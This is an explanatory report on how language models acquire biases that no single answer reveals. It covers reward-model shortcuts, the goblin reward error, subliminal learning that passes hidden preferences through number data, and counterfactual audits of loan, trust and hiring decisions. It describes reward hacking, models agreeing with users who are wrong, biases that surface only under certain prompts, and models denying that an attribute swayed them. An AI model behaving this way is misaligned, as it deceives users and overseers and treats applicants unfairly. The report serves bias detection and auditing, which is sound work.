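# Detecting learned biases that leave no visible trace in a language model's answers

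## What it means for a bias to leave no visible trace

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and make judgments, such as screening job applicants, assessing loan requests or grading the answers of other models. Training can leave a model with a learned bias, which is a systematic tendency to judge differently when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the age or religion of the person described. Some learned biases are apparent from what the model writes, but others change only how often it gives one reasonable answer rather than another, so a person who reads the answers one at a time finds nothing wrong with any of them. Researchers look for these hidden biases mostly by comparing large numbers of answers or by examining the model's internal computations.

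### The goblin case

A hidden bias is easiest to understand by comparison with a habit that anyone could see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

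A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, one of which, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with the creature words. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction as with it, and some answers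 with goblins in them ended up among the training examples for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty score and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so for Codex, its coding tool, the company relied on a written instruction instead. The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which says the model must "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

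Every stage of the inquiry depended on having a word to count. OpenAI used the word to measure the rise, find the personality where it was concentrated, sort the training answers into two piles and search the data for examples to remove. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong the following week, mainly warns that people noticed only because the error had "compressed into a single noun". Its author expects most errors of this type to be shifts in distributions, such as how often a model calls a tool or which framing it picks when a question is ambiguous, and suspects that they are far more common than the episodes anyone has noticed. How common they are is a guess, since nobody has counted the unnoticed ones, but the mechanism behind them is well documented and doesn't require the rewarded feature to be a word.

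### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Asked for a rating from 1 to 10, a model might assign a probability of 30% to 6, 50% to 7 and 20% to 8. The user sees only the number drawn.

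The model computes these probabilities from the question through many layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which change only when someone trains the model. The intermediate results are called activations. The model computes them afresh for each text, and researchers can search them for signs of what it has registered about that text.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. During pre-training, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set, often examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of copying examples, and each answer receives a score. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, typically on records of which of two answers people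 preferred. They can also come from a general-purpose language model that grades each answer against a written list of criteria. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities increasingly improve through techniques applied after pre-training, so the quality of these scores matters more than it used to.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score from such a judge as a sum of three terms:

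score = true quality + bias + noise

If a judge scores answers with some feature slightly higher, training can build that feature into the model, even when the difference is too small to notice in any one score. The bias pushes in the same direction each time, so its effect can accumulate over many thousands of training steps, while noise tends to cancel because it has no constant direction.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Readers can inspect this chain of thought, but the model generates it token by token, like any other text. Nothing in that process guarantees that it mentions everything that influenced the answer, though it often looks like a full account.

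### A shift that no single answer contains

Suppose the same kind of reward error affected a judgment instead of a noun. A developer trains a model to read a short description of a stranger and rate, from 1 to 10, how far that person can be trusted. The scorer rewards high ratings slightly too much when the stranger is over sixty. (Researchers have asked existing models similar questions and measured how demographic details affect the answers.) After training, the average rating for people over sixty is 0.1 points higher than it would otherwise have been.

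For one such person, the probabilities might have moved as follows.

| Rating | Without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 25% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 25% |
| Average | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The three possible ratings are the same as before, and so are the reasons a model might write to go with them. A reader who already suspected exactly this bias and then saw an 8 could raise the odds that the suspicion was right by a factor of 1.25, which is 25% divided by 20%. A 7 would be no evidence. Other readers would have no reason to suspect a bias, because an 8 is an ordinary answer, unlike a goblin in a reply about databases.

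Some developers switch off the random draw and always take the most probable answer. In the example, that gives a 7 in both columns, so the shift disappears for this person. It still affects people for whom 7 and 8 were almost equally probable, because a small shift is enough to change which is more probable. Their rating changes by a full point, but a reader still can't know what it would have been for a younger person with the same description.

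None of OpenAI's steps would have got started here. Users complain about tics they can see, but each of these users sees only a plausible number. Searching the text for "7" would not isolate the bias, because "7" occurs everywhere. An investigator would have to think of age, out of all the attributes a description might contain, before sorting the training answers into two piles. Filtering the data afterwards would also be hard, because there is no offending word to remove and a preference can even pass from one model to another through data on unrelated subjects.

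The example depends on the difference between a single answer and a model's distribution of answers, meaning the probability that it gives each possible answer across all the questions people ask it. A learned bias is a property of the distribution. It is a systematic shift in the model's decisions, produced by training, that depends on an attribute that should not matter to the task. A visible trace is a feature of a single answer, such as an odd word or a stated preference, that could make a reader suspect the bias but falls well short of proving it. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and it took counting to show that anything was wrong. But a few goblins and gremlins were enough to make a researcher ask for the count.

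Real models produce decisions that fit the description. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in roles such as loan officer, using pairs of inputs that differed in one attribute. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that was identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Either text would pass as the work of a competent loan officer, and someone who received only one would have no cause for complaint. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of roughly 90 loans.

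The same case shows that the visibility of a bias is a matter of degree. Where the decision flipped, 12.4% of the responses referred to religion in connection with the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues count responses that mention religion only to say it was not a factor. Someone who read many loan decisions would have come across a few of these responses and might have begun to suspect a bias.

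Readers can also miss traces that are there. Wang and colleagues deliberately biased an automated judge toward certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format, then used it to train small models. A second judge could mark each of these features as present or absent in a given answer. Yet they argue that a single response may look perfectly fluent, and that the pattern becomes clear only when someone compares answers from early and late in training. Of six training runs in which a model had learned to exploit the judge, automated monitors that examined each step separately missed three, while agents that could compare different stages of the training log missed none. Bias in the trust ratings would be even harder to detect, because a second judge could not tell from a single 7 whether it was biased.

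### Diffuse and narrow biases

A bias can go unnoticed because it is small or because it is rare. A diffuse bias shifts many judgments slightly, while a narrow bias is strong but appears only on a few topics or prompts. Both can have the same effect on the average rating, since shifting every rating by 0.1 points changes the average as much as shifting 2% of ratings by 5 points.

The diffuse bias and the narrow bias are hard to find for different reasons. The diffuse bias affects every answer without making any single answer look biased, so an auditor needs a large number of answers and a way of comparing them. With the narrow bias, a rating that is off by 5 points on a ten-point scale may well look strange to anyone who sees it, but 100 prompts picked at random would miss the affected topic about 13% of the time. If the topic makes up one prompt in ten thousand, they would almost certainly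 miss it. A narrow bias can also leave no visible trace on its own topic, for instance when a model comparing several equally good products always recommends the same one.

Many real habits are partly concentrated in a few responses and partly spread across the rest. For example, two thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from 2.5% of its responses, which makes the habit look narrow, but the remaining third was spread thinly over all the others.

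### A shift is not yet an injustice

This report uses "bias" as a description, without the accusation the word carries in ordinary speech. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise use it for any systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute, and leave it to a later audit to decide whether the shift is inappropriate. The definition of a learned bias above is somewhat narrower, since it also requires that the attribute should not matter to the task, but it does not require the shift to be unjust. A model that gives better marks to essays with shorter titles has a learned bias, though it is difficult to say whom it wrongs. A model that approves more loans for members of minority religions also has one, and people can agree on the size of that shift while disagreeing about whether it is discrimination or a welcome correction of discrimination elsewhere.

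It is useful to ask whether a decision shifts, and by how much, separately from whether the shift is unfair, because experiments can settle only the first question. The second depends on law, context and moral views.

### Four cases at the border

The goblin metaphors are a systematic verbal tic produced by training. They are not a learned bias in the sense used here, because a metaphor is not a decision about anything, and they are easy to see in the answers. But the score that produced them was biased in this sense, because its judgment shifted with an irrelevant attribute. It rated answers to the same problem higher when they contained a creature word. Each score would have looked ordinary on its own, which made the bias much harder to see than the habit it caused. OpenAI found the bias only because it could work back from the habit.

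A model may write that it trusts older people more. If its ratings shift accordingly, it has a learned bias with a visible trace, and a single answer is enough to raise suspicion. If its ratings do not shift, it has no bias, whatever it has written. A model's ratings may also shift with age while it gives a sincere-sounding assurance that age played no part, which is why its own account is an uncertain guide.

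Stated reasons are always incomplete, so a legitimate criterion can go unmentioned. A loan officer who rejects an application because of the applicant's debts may not add that the applicant's income was also low. Leaving out a factor is therefore no sign of bias if the factor is relevant to the task, but relevance is often debatable. In the hiring test by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model QwQ-32B invited candidates with stronger Spanish to interview 4 percentage points more often, largely without citing the language as a reason. This may be sound judgment if the job involves Spanish-speaking customers, but otherwise it meets the definition of a learned bias. The statistical result looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the job description to tell them apart.

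*Random inconsistency.* Because a model's answers are randomly sampled, it can approve an application and reject an identical copy a minute later. This inconsistency may be a serious fault, but it is not a bias. It can also produce different decisions on two applications that differ only in religion, so a single pair, even one as striking as the example of the two debt ratios, does not establish a bias. A bias shows up as a tendency to favour one religion across many pairs. If a model reaches opposite decisions on 100 pairs, random inconsistency can explain religion A coming out ahead in 50 of them, but not in 80. An even split can still hide narrower biases that cancel out. If a model favours A for car loans and disfavours it to the same degree for mortgages, the biases appear only when the two kinds of loan are counted separately.

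## How training creates preferences nobody intended

The trust-rating example assumed a scorer that slightly overrated one kind of answer. Such an error can arise unintentionally. A reward model can learn a shortcut from people's choices between answers. A model trained on another model's output can pick up a preference that is never mentioned in that output, and an evaluator with a preference can pass it on just by choosing between answers.

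### Shortcuts in reward models

To train a reward model on people's choices, developers typically use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

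Even a slight tilt in people's choices is enough to teach a reward model to favor a feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had picked it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that scored answers on jargon alone would fit those choices best by giving answers with jargon about 0.18 points more. People picked lists over unstructured answers 65.5% of the time, which by the same calculation would earn lists an extra 0.64 points.

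Real reward models respond to many features of an answer besides jargon. People may have preferred some of those answers because they were more accurate, and the answers just happened to use technical terms. If a reward model can detect accuracy, its scores will depend mostly on that. Otherwise it may learn to reward jargon, which is easier to detect, and will then reward it in wrong answers too.

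Further training can magnify the excess. People picked the jargon only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model in the example always scores it higher when two answers are otherwise equal. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the standard version, training that runs to its optimum multiplies the odds of an answer with the feature by e^(lead / penalty weight), other things being equal. With a lead of 0.18 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds grow sixfold, so a model that used jargon in 20% of its answers would use it in about 60% after training. The same calculation applies if the feature is a high trust rating for a stranger over sixty.

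To test whether reward models exaggerate people's preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, having more of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people mildly disliked what the model rewarded. The main exception was list structure, which people also liked. The correlations don't prove that the training data caused the bias, but a further experiment makes it likely. When the researchers trained reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the feature, the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing answers with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. For flattery, however, the models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6%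 to 44.4%.

Better reward models still have such shortcuts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. Reward models are known to favour long answers, and developers had tried to train this out of several newer ones. On school mathematics problems, the oldest model still favoured wordy solutions, but several of the newer ones had overcorrected and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer cut the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise got right, the model preferred the response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

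Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer's style was of one language model compared with others, and found that this correlated with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. This would be the hardest bias to see in a single answer, because it depends on how likely a certain model would have been to write the text, not on any word that can be counted.

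The researchers reduced the biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list by removing one direction from the reward model's activations. The same method did not work for agreement with users, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. The researchers did not test whether models trained on the reward model's scores take on its biases. The goblin case and the experiments by Wang and colleagues show that this can happen, but not how often with biases as small as the one about style.

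### Preferences carried by unrelated data

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that such text can pass on a preference that appears nowhere in it. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) telling it that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

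The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistent in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In one common set-up, owls rose from 1.3% to 10.9% of answers with an owl-loving teacher, and cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0% with a cat-loving one. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggests that the numbers don't encode owls in a general way and affect only models built like the teacher.

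The same route that passes on a harmless preference for an animal can also pass on a rule that depends on who is asking or being described. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student whose only training text was the teacher's number lists then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The researchers also gave the student the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which developers who train on ordinary text from another model don't usually have.

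In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which makes the teacher favour owls and, as a side effect, makes some numbers slightly more probable. A student can learn to predict those numbers by shifting its own activations the same way, which makes it favour owls too. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, the resulting numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. When they added the direction without any prompt, the numbers did transmit it. Different models represent owls by different directions, which would explain why the preference seldom passes between different models.

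Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, followed the shift through training. They gave each of the teacher's replies a preference gap:

gap = log P(reply with the biased prompt) − average log P(reply with neutral prompts)

A positive gap means the bias made the reply more likely. If the prompt changes the replies at all, the average gap must be positive, because the teacher wrote the replies with that prompt. Many individual replies still have a negative gap. The training set therefore has a bias spread across many replies, which no single list of numbers reveals.

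At the start of training, a reply's gap barely predicted how far it would push the student toward the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the replies into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group. After 200 steps, a group's average gap and its student's total drift had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over a group raises a correlation by itself, but small consistent pushes also add up during training, as a judge's bias does. The researchers also penalised the student whenever it drifted too far along the direction. In a version with a malicious teacher, this cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, which suggests that the drift causes much of the behaviour.

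### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them, built from two much smaller tables of numbers. A setting called the rank controls how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank. The cat preference, for example, peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and had fallen to 1.2% by rank 256. They found no effect with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Blank and colleagues did not find it under full fine-tuning either.

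Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this pattern came from the experimental settings. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the inverted U disappeared and the lowest ranks transmitted the preference most strongly. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which tested for the trait in generated images as well as in answers, also found that the trait persisted at rank 256 and that fully fine-tuned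 students produced more cats than the original model.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the preference is a simple change that fits all the examples at once. A student model with little freedom has to rely on such a change, while one with more freedom can memorise the examples unless there are too many. Penalties that keep the weights small also strengthened the effect, which fits this explanation. Constraints on training thus strengthened hidden preferences, which the researchers had expected them to suppress.

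The claim that LoRA causes the effect has therefore not held up, but another finding by Nief and colleagues has not been overturned. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under a prompt that identified it as Qwen. Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their results do not test this finding. An auditor who tested the student only under the Qwen prompt would have missed the bias.

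### A judge that only picks winners

In the owl experiment, the biased model wrote the training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a biased judge could pass on its preference without writing anything. A neutral student produced five continuations for each list of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with a prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers scored each continuation by how much more probable the judge found it with that prompt than with a neutral one, rather than by its quality. This score is essentially the preference gap that Liu and colleagues use. They labelled the continuation with the largest gap as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. Then they trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more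 probable relative to rejected ones.

The judge's probabilities determined the label for each pair and also which two of the five continuations went into it. The judge therefore had more influence than the label alone, which the researchers describe as a single bit of information per pair. In a second test, they isolated the label's effect by training another student on the same pairs with the labels reversed and comparing both students with a control student whose judge had no favourite animal.

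| Judge's favourite | Shift, original labels | Shift, reversed labels | Higher than control, original labels | Higher than control, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 44% | 28% |

The shifts are changes in a preference score based on the probabilities the student gives to five animals in multiple-choice questions. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the student rated the judge's favourite higher than the control did, where 50% would mean no difference. For cats and lions, reversing the labels reversed the effect, so the labels alone could shift the student's preference in either direction. The lion shift was larger than the +1.40 measured when a lion-loving teacher wrote the data itself. For pandas, there was little or no effect.

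A more realistic judge had far less influence. When the researchers showed the prompted judge two continuations and asked which it preferred, the student trained on its choices did not move reliably toward the target. When the target was cats, this student rated them lower on every question than the student trained on reversed labels did. A judge that acquired its bias through fine-tuning did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. A second round of training did not consistently strengthen the effect. The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden preference when researchers compute them from the judge's probabilities and the judge and student are copies of the same model. Most AI judges give verdicts in words or scores, and there is only weak evidence that a preference could pass through those.

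### Checking the training data instead of the model

One precaution against hidden preferences is to check the training data first. For human preference pairs, this can mean simply counting how often people chose the answer with a given feature. Someone has to think of the feature, though automated searches can suggest candidates. The count also can't show whether a preference is a mistake. People favored structured answers more often than they favored jargon, but the larger imbalance was less worrying. Reward models and people agreed more on structure than on any other feature, and disagreed on jargon more than half the time.

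Reading or filtering the data is of little use when a teacher model passes on a preference, such as a favourite animal, through numbers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of such data and let it propose system prompts that might have produced them. It never named the animal in 20 runs. Their own method, which named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, searches for the prompt that makes the data most probable. In theory this is the teacher's real prompt, since no other prompt fits the data as well. The method first optimises a string of numerical vectors in place of words, then asks the model to put the vectors into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best.

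Hu and colleagues also tried the method on preference pairs. From 740,000 real pairs, they selected the 25,000 whose labels best matched a prompt to always agree with the user. Models trained on these pairs became more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model that selected the pairs. The method recovered clear descriptions of the trait with some models but missed it with others. On randomly chosen pairs, it almost always returned generic prompts, so false alarms were rare.

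The method was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a vector added to its activations instead of from a prompt. This matters because a bias that a teacher acquired by accident would not come from a prompt either, and there may be no short description that fits it well.

A second difficulty is that the same data can have very different effects. Depending on the training method, the 25,800 cat examples produced almost no preference in one student and an overwhelming one in another, so a harmless trial run does not show that the data is safe to use with other settings. Hu and colleagues identified the animal even from data that had barely changed their students' preferences, so detecting a preference in the data does not mean that a model trained on it will acquire that preference.

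When a biased judge labels answers written by a neutral model, the preference is in the labels, so checking the answers would miss it. An auditor could compare the labels with another judge's, but when the answers are lists of arbitrary numbers, neither answer is better, so there is no correct label to compare with. Checking the new data also cannot reveal a preference the model had before this round of training. Finding that preference requires comparing the model with its earlier version.

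## Changing one attribute at a time

The simplest experiment for an auditor who has only the finished model is to ask it the same question twice with one detail changed. If the answers differ consistently over many such pairs, the detail must be affecting them, even if each answer looks reasonable by itself.

### Counterfactual pairs and the average effect

Two inputs that are alike except for one attribute form a counterfactual pair. One text might describe a loan applicant aged 20 and the other the same applicant aged 60. The average effect of the attribute is the average difference between the model's decisions on the two versions:

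average effect = sum over all pairs of (decision with A − decision with B) / number of pairs

When the decision is a rating or an amount of money, the auditor subtracts one number from the other. For yes-or-no decisions such as approving a loan, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so the average effect is the difference between the two approval rates. Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-percentage-point preference for minority religions was an average effect of this kind. Because models sample their answers at random, an auditor may also run each version several times and average the results.

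In a bank's records, older applicants may be approved for loans more often because they have more savings. A counterfactual pair changes the applicant's age but keeps the savings the same, so savings cannot explain a difference between the two decisions.

The average effect measures how the model responds to the attribute now, which can differ from how the latest training changed that response. In the trust-rating example, the faulty scorer added 0.1 points for people over sixty. If the model had previously rated them 0.3 points lower than younger people, the pairs would show an average effect of −0.2, and an auditor who didn't know about the earlier ratings might conclude that the scorer was biased against older people.

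### From job applications to language models

Social scientists developed the method to study employers. Surveys leave out much of what an employer learns about an applicant, so two workers who look alike in the data may have seemed quite different to the employer at the interview. Some researchers sent matched pairs of actors to apply for jobs, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about.

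Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both difficulties by sending employers résumés. They adapted real résumés from job-search websites and answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They sent most employers two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among African-Americans. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but not recognised as African-American by many people.

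Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names.

Hardly any single employer's behaviour would have looked suspicious. For 83% of the advertisements, the employer called nobody. The bias was in the difference between the 74 cases where the only callback went to a White applicant and the 33 where it went to an African-American applicant.

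Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names, so they assigned names at random to make the groups comparable. A language model, by contrast, normally starts each conversation with no record of the last one, so an auditor can show it both versions of the same text, thousands of times if necessary.

### How much a model trusts a stranger

Lerman and Dover (2025) applied this kind of experiment to trust in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2026. They gave a model five scenarios, each with a different task: judge a senior manager, set a loan for a friend's new business, choose a donation to a friend's nonprofit, decide how many days to travel with a trip instructor, or decide how many hours to leave children with a babysitter.

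The descriptions presented the person as high or low in each of competence, benevolence and integrity, and gave an age (20, 40 or 60), a gender (male or female) and a religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). The researchers ran each of the 144 possible descriptions 12 times with each of five models in each of the five scenarios, for a total of 43,200 simulations. They also recruited about 1,000 people, about 200 per scenario, each of whom judged one description.

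Each simulated conversation had three steps. In the loan scenario, the first message described the friend and asked about the chances of success, and the second asked for an exact amount with no explanation. The third asked the model to rate the friend on 17 statements about competence, benevolence and integrity. Lerman and Dover then fitted a regression, a formula that expresses the decision as a sum of contributions from different factors:

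trust = constant + contributions of the three trait ratings + contributions of gender, age and religion + error

The baseline is a 20-year-old Christian woman. The tables show the estimated dollar amount that each other attribute added or subtracted, with the trait ratings held constant. An asterisk marks estimates that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the attribute had no effect. The regressions for these two scenarios list Gemini 2 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the study mostly discusses newer Gemini models.

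Loan:

| | Male | Age 40 | Age 60 | Muslim | Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5,415* | +21,776* | +23,155* | −6,156* | +3,017 |
| GPT-4o mini | +2,676* | +13,250* | +16,626* | −4,955* | +1,749* |
| o3-mini | +7,302* | +25,088* | +34,683* | −554 | +13,860* |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +1,912* | +8,816* | +10,788* | −275 | +2,619* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +7,684* | +11,791* | +14,517* | +925 | +13,094* |
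| People | −4,270 | −3,000 | −4,174 | +3,746 | +4,518 |

Donation:

| | Male | Age 40 | Age 60 | Muslim | Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −26 | +90* | +107* | +113* | +17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | +845* | +899* | +191 | +431* |
| o3-mini | +356* | +1,311* | +1,684* | −149 | +886* |
| Gemini 2 Flash | −67* | +5 | +96* | +24 | −31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4 | +29 | +127* | +41* | +92* |
| People | −984 | +715 | +1,041 | +576 | −16 |

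All five models lent more to men and to older people. For GPT-5, being 60 instead of 20 raised the loan by as much as an extra 1.4 points of competence on a five-point scale. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini lent Muslims about $5,000 to $6,000 less than Christians, while the other three models lent the two groups almost the same amount. In donations, however, GPT-5 gave Muslims slightly more than Christians.

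The study's comparison of models with people is partly inconclusive. In Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), Dover says that AI's biases can be "more systematic, more predictable, and sometimes stronger" than people's. The figures support "more systematic" and, for age in the loan scenario, "stronger". But for donations, the human gender estimate of −984 is larger in size than any model's, and the human estimate for age 60 is larger than every model's except o3-mini's. None of the human estimates has an asterisk because there were only about 200 people per scenario and they disagreed widely. The regression accounted for 4% of the variation in people's loans, compared with 23% to 64% for the models. People may be as biased as some of these models without the study being able to detect it.

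Whether the age effect is a learned bias depends on whether age should matter to the decision. A lender might argue that a 20-year-old has had little time to gain experience or save money, even if the description calls the person competent. Most of the increase does come between ages 20 and 40. From 40 to 60, GPT-5 added only about $1,400, though o3-mini added nearly $10,000. A similar argument would be harder to make for gender or religion.

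The regression also measures something slightly different from the average effect. If a model rates older people as more competent and lends them more for that reason, the regression counts some of the age effect under competence instead of age. The models also rated traits after naming an amount, in the same conversation, so the amount may have influenced the ratings. Lerman and Dover acknowledge that measuring both together could inflate the results, and they recommend separating the two steps in future.

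The study does not show where the biases came from. Lerman and Dover tested finished commercial models whose training data is not fully public, and they say that the origin of a specific behaviour is difficult to trace. The preference for older borrowers could have come from the pre-training text, a reward model or the examples chosen for fine-tuning. Comparing the models with the human group does not identify the source either, because the people in that group did not write the training text. The differences between models suggest that details of training matter, but they do not show which details are responsible.

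The biases also did not carry over from one scenario to another. When the models judged a senior manager on a five-point scale, each demographic factor changed the result by less than 0.1 points. Gemini 2 Flash, which had the smallest age effect on loans, shortened the trip by almost 18 days when the instructor was 60 instead of 20. An auditor who had tested only the manager scenario would have reported that these models hardly responded to age, gender or religion.

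### Biases that a simple test misses

Even for a single task, the result can depend on details that seem unrelated to the attribute. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide whether to interview job candidates. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

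These warnings seemed to work when the prompt had little other context. The four open models in the test had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in their interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

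The gap in those three commercial models disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer. It returned when they also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Across the main tests, the differences reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite racial bias among employers.

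Selectivity can matter because a bias changes a yes-or-no decision only for candidates near the cutoff. If a model accepts or rejects almost everyone, the average effect will be close to zero even if the model strongly favors one group. Karvonen and Marks had this problem with Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly all candidates under the top-10% rule, so they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.

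The effect of the company details is harder to explain. The phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds might have prompted the models to favour some groups, but gaps of similar size remained when the researchers removed them all.

These tests were still simpler than real hiring, since they typically lacked a detailed job description. It is therefore unclear how large the gaps would be in practice. The experiments do show that a result near zero applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it. This makes it hard to certify a model as unbiased, because its users will write prompts that no auditor tried.

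### Edits that should change nothing

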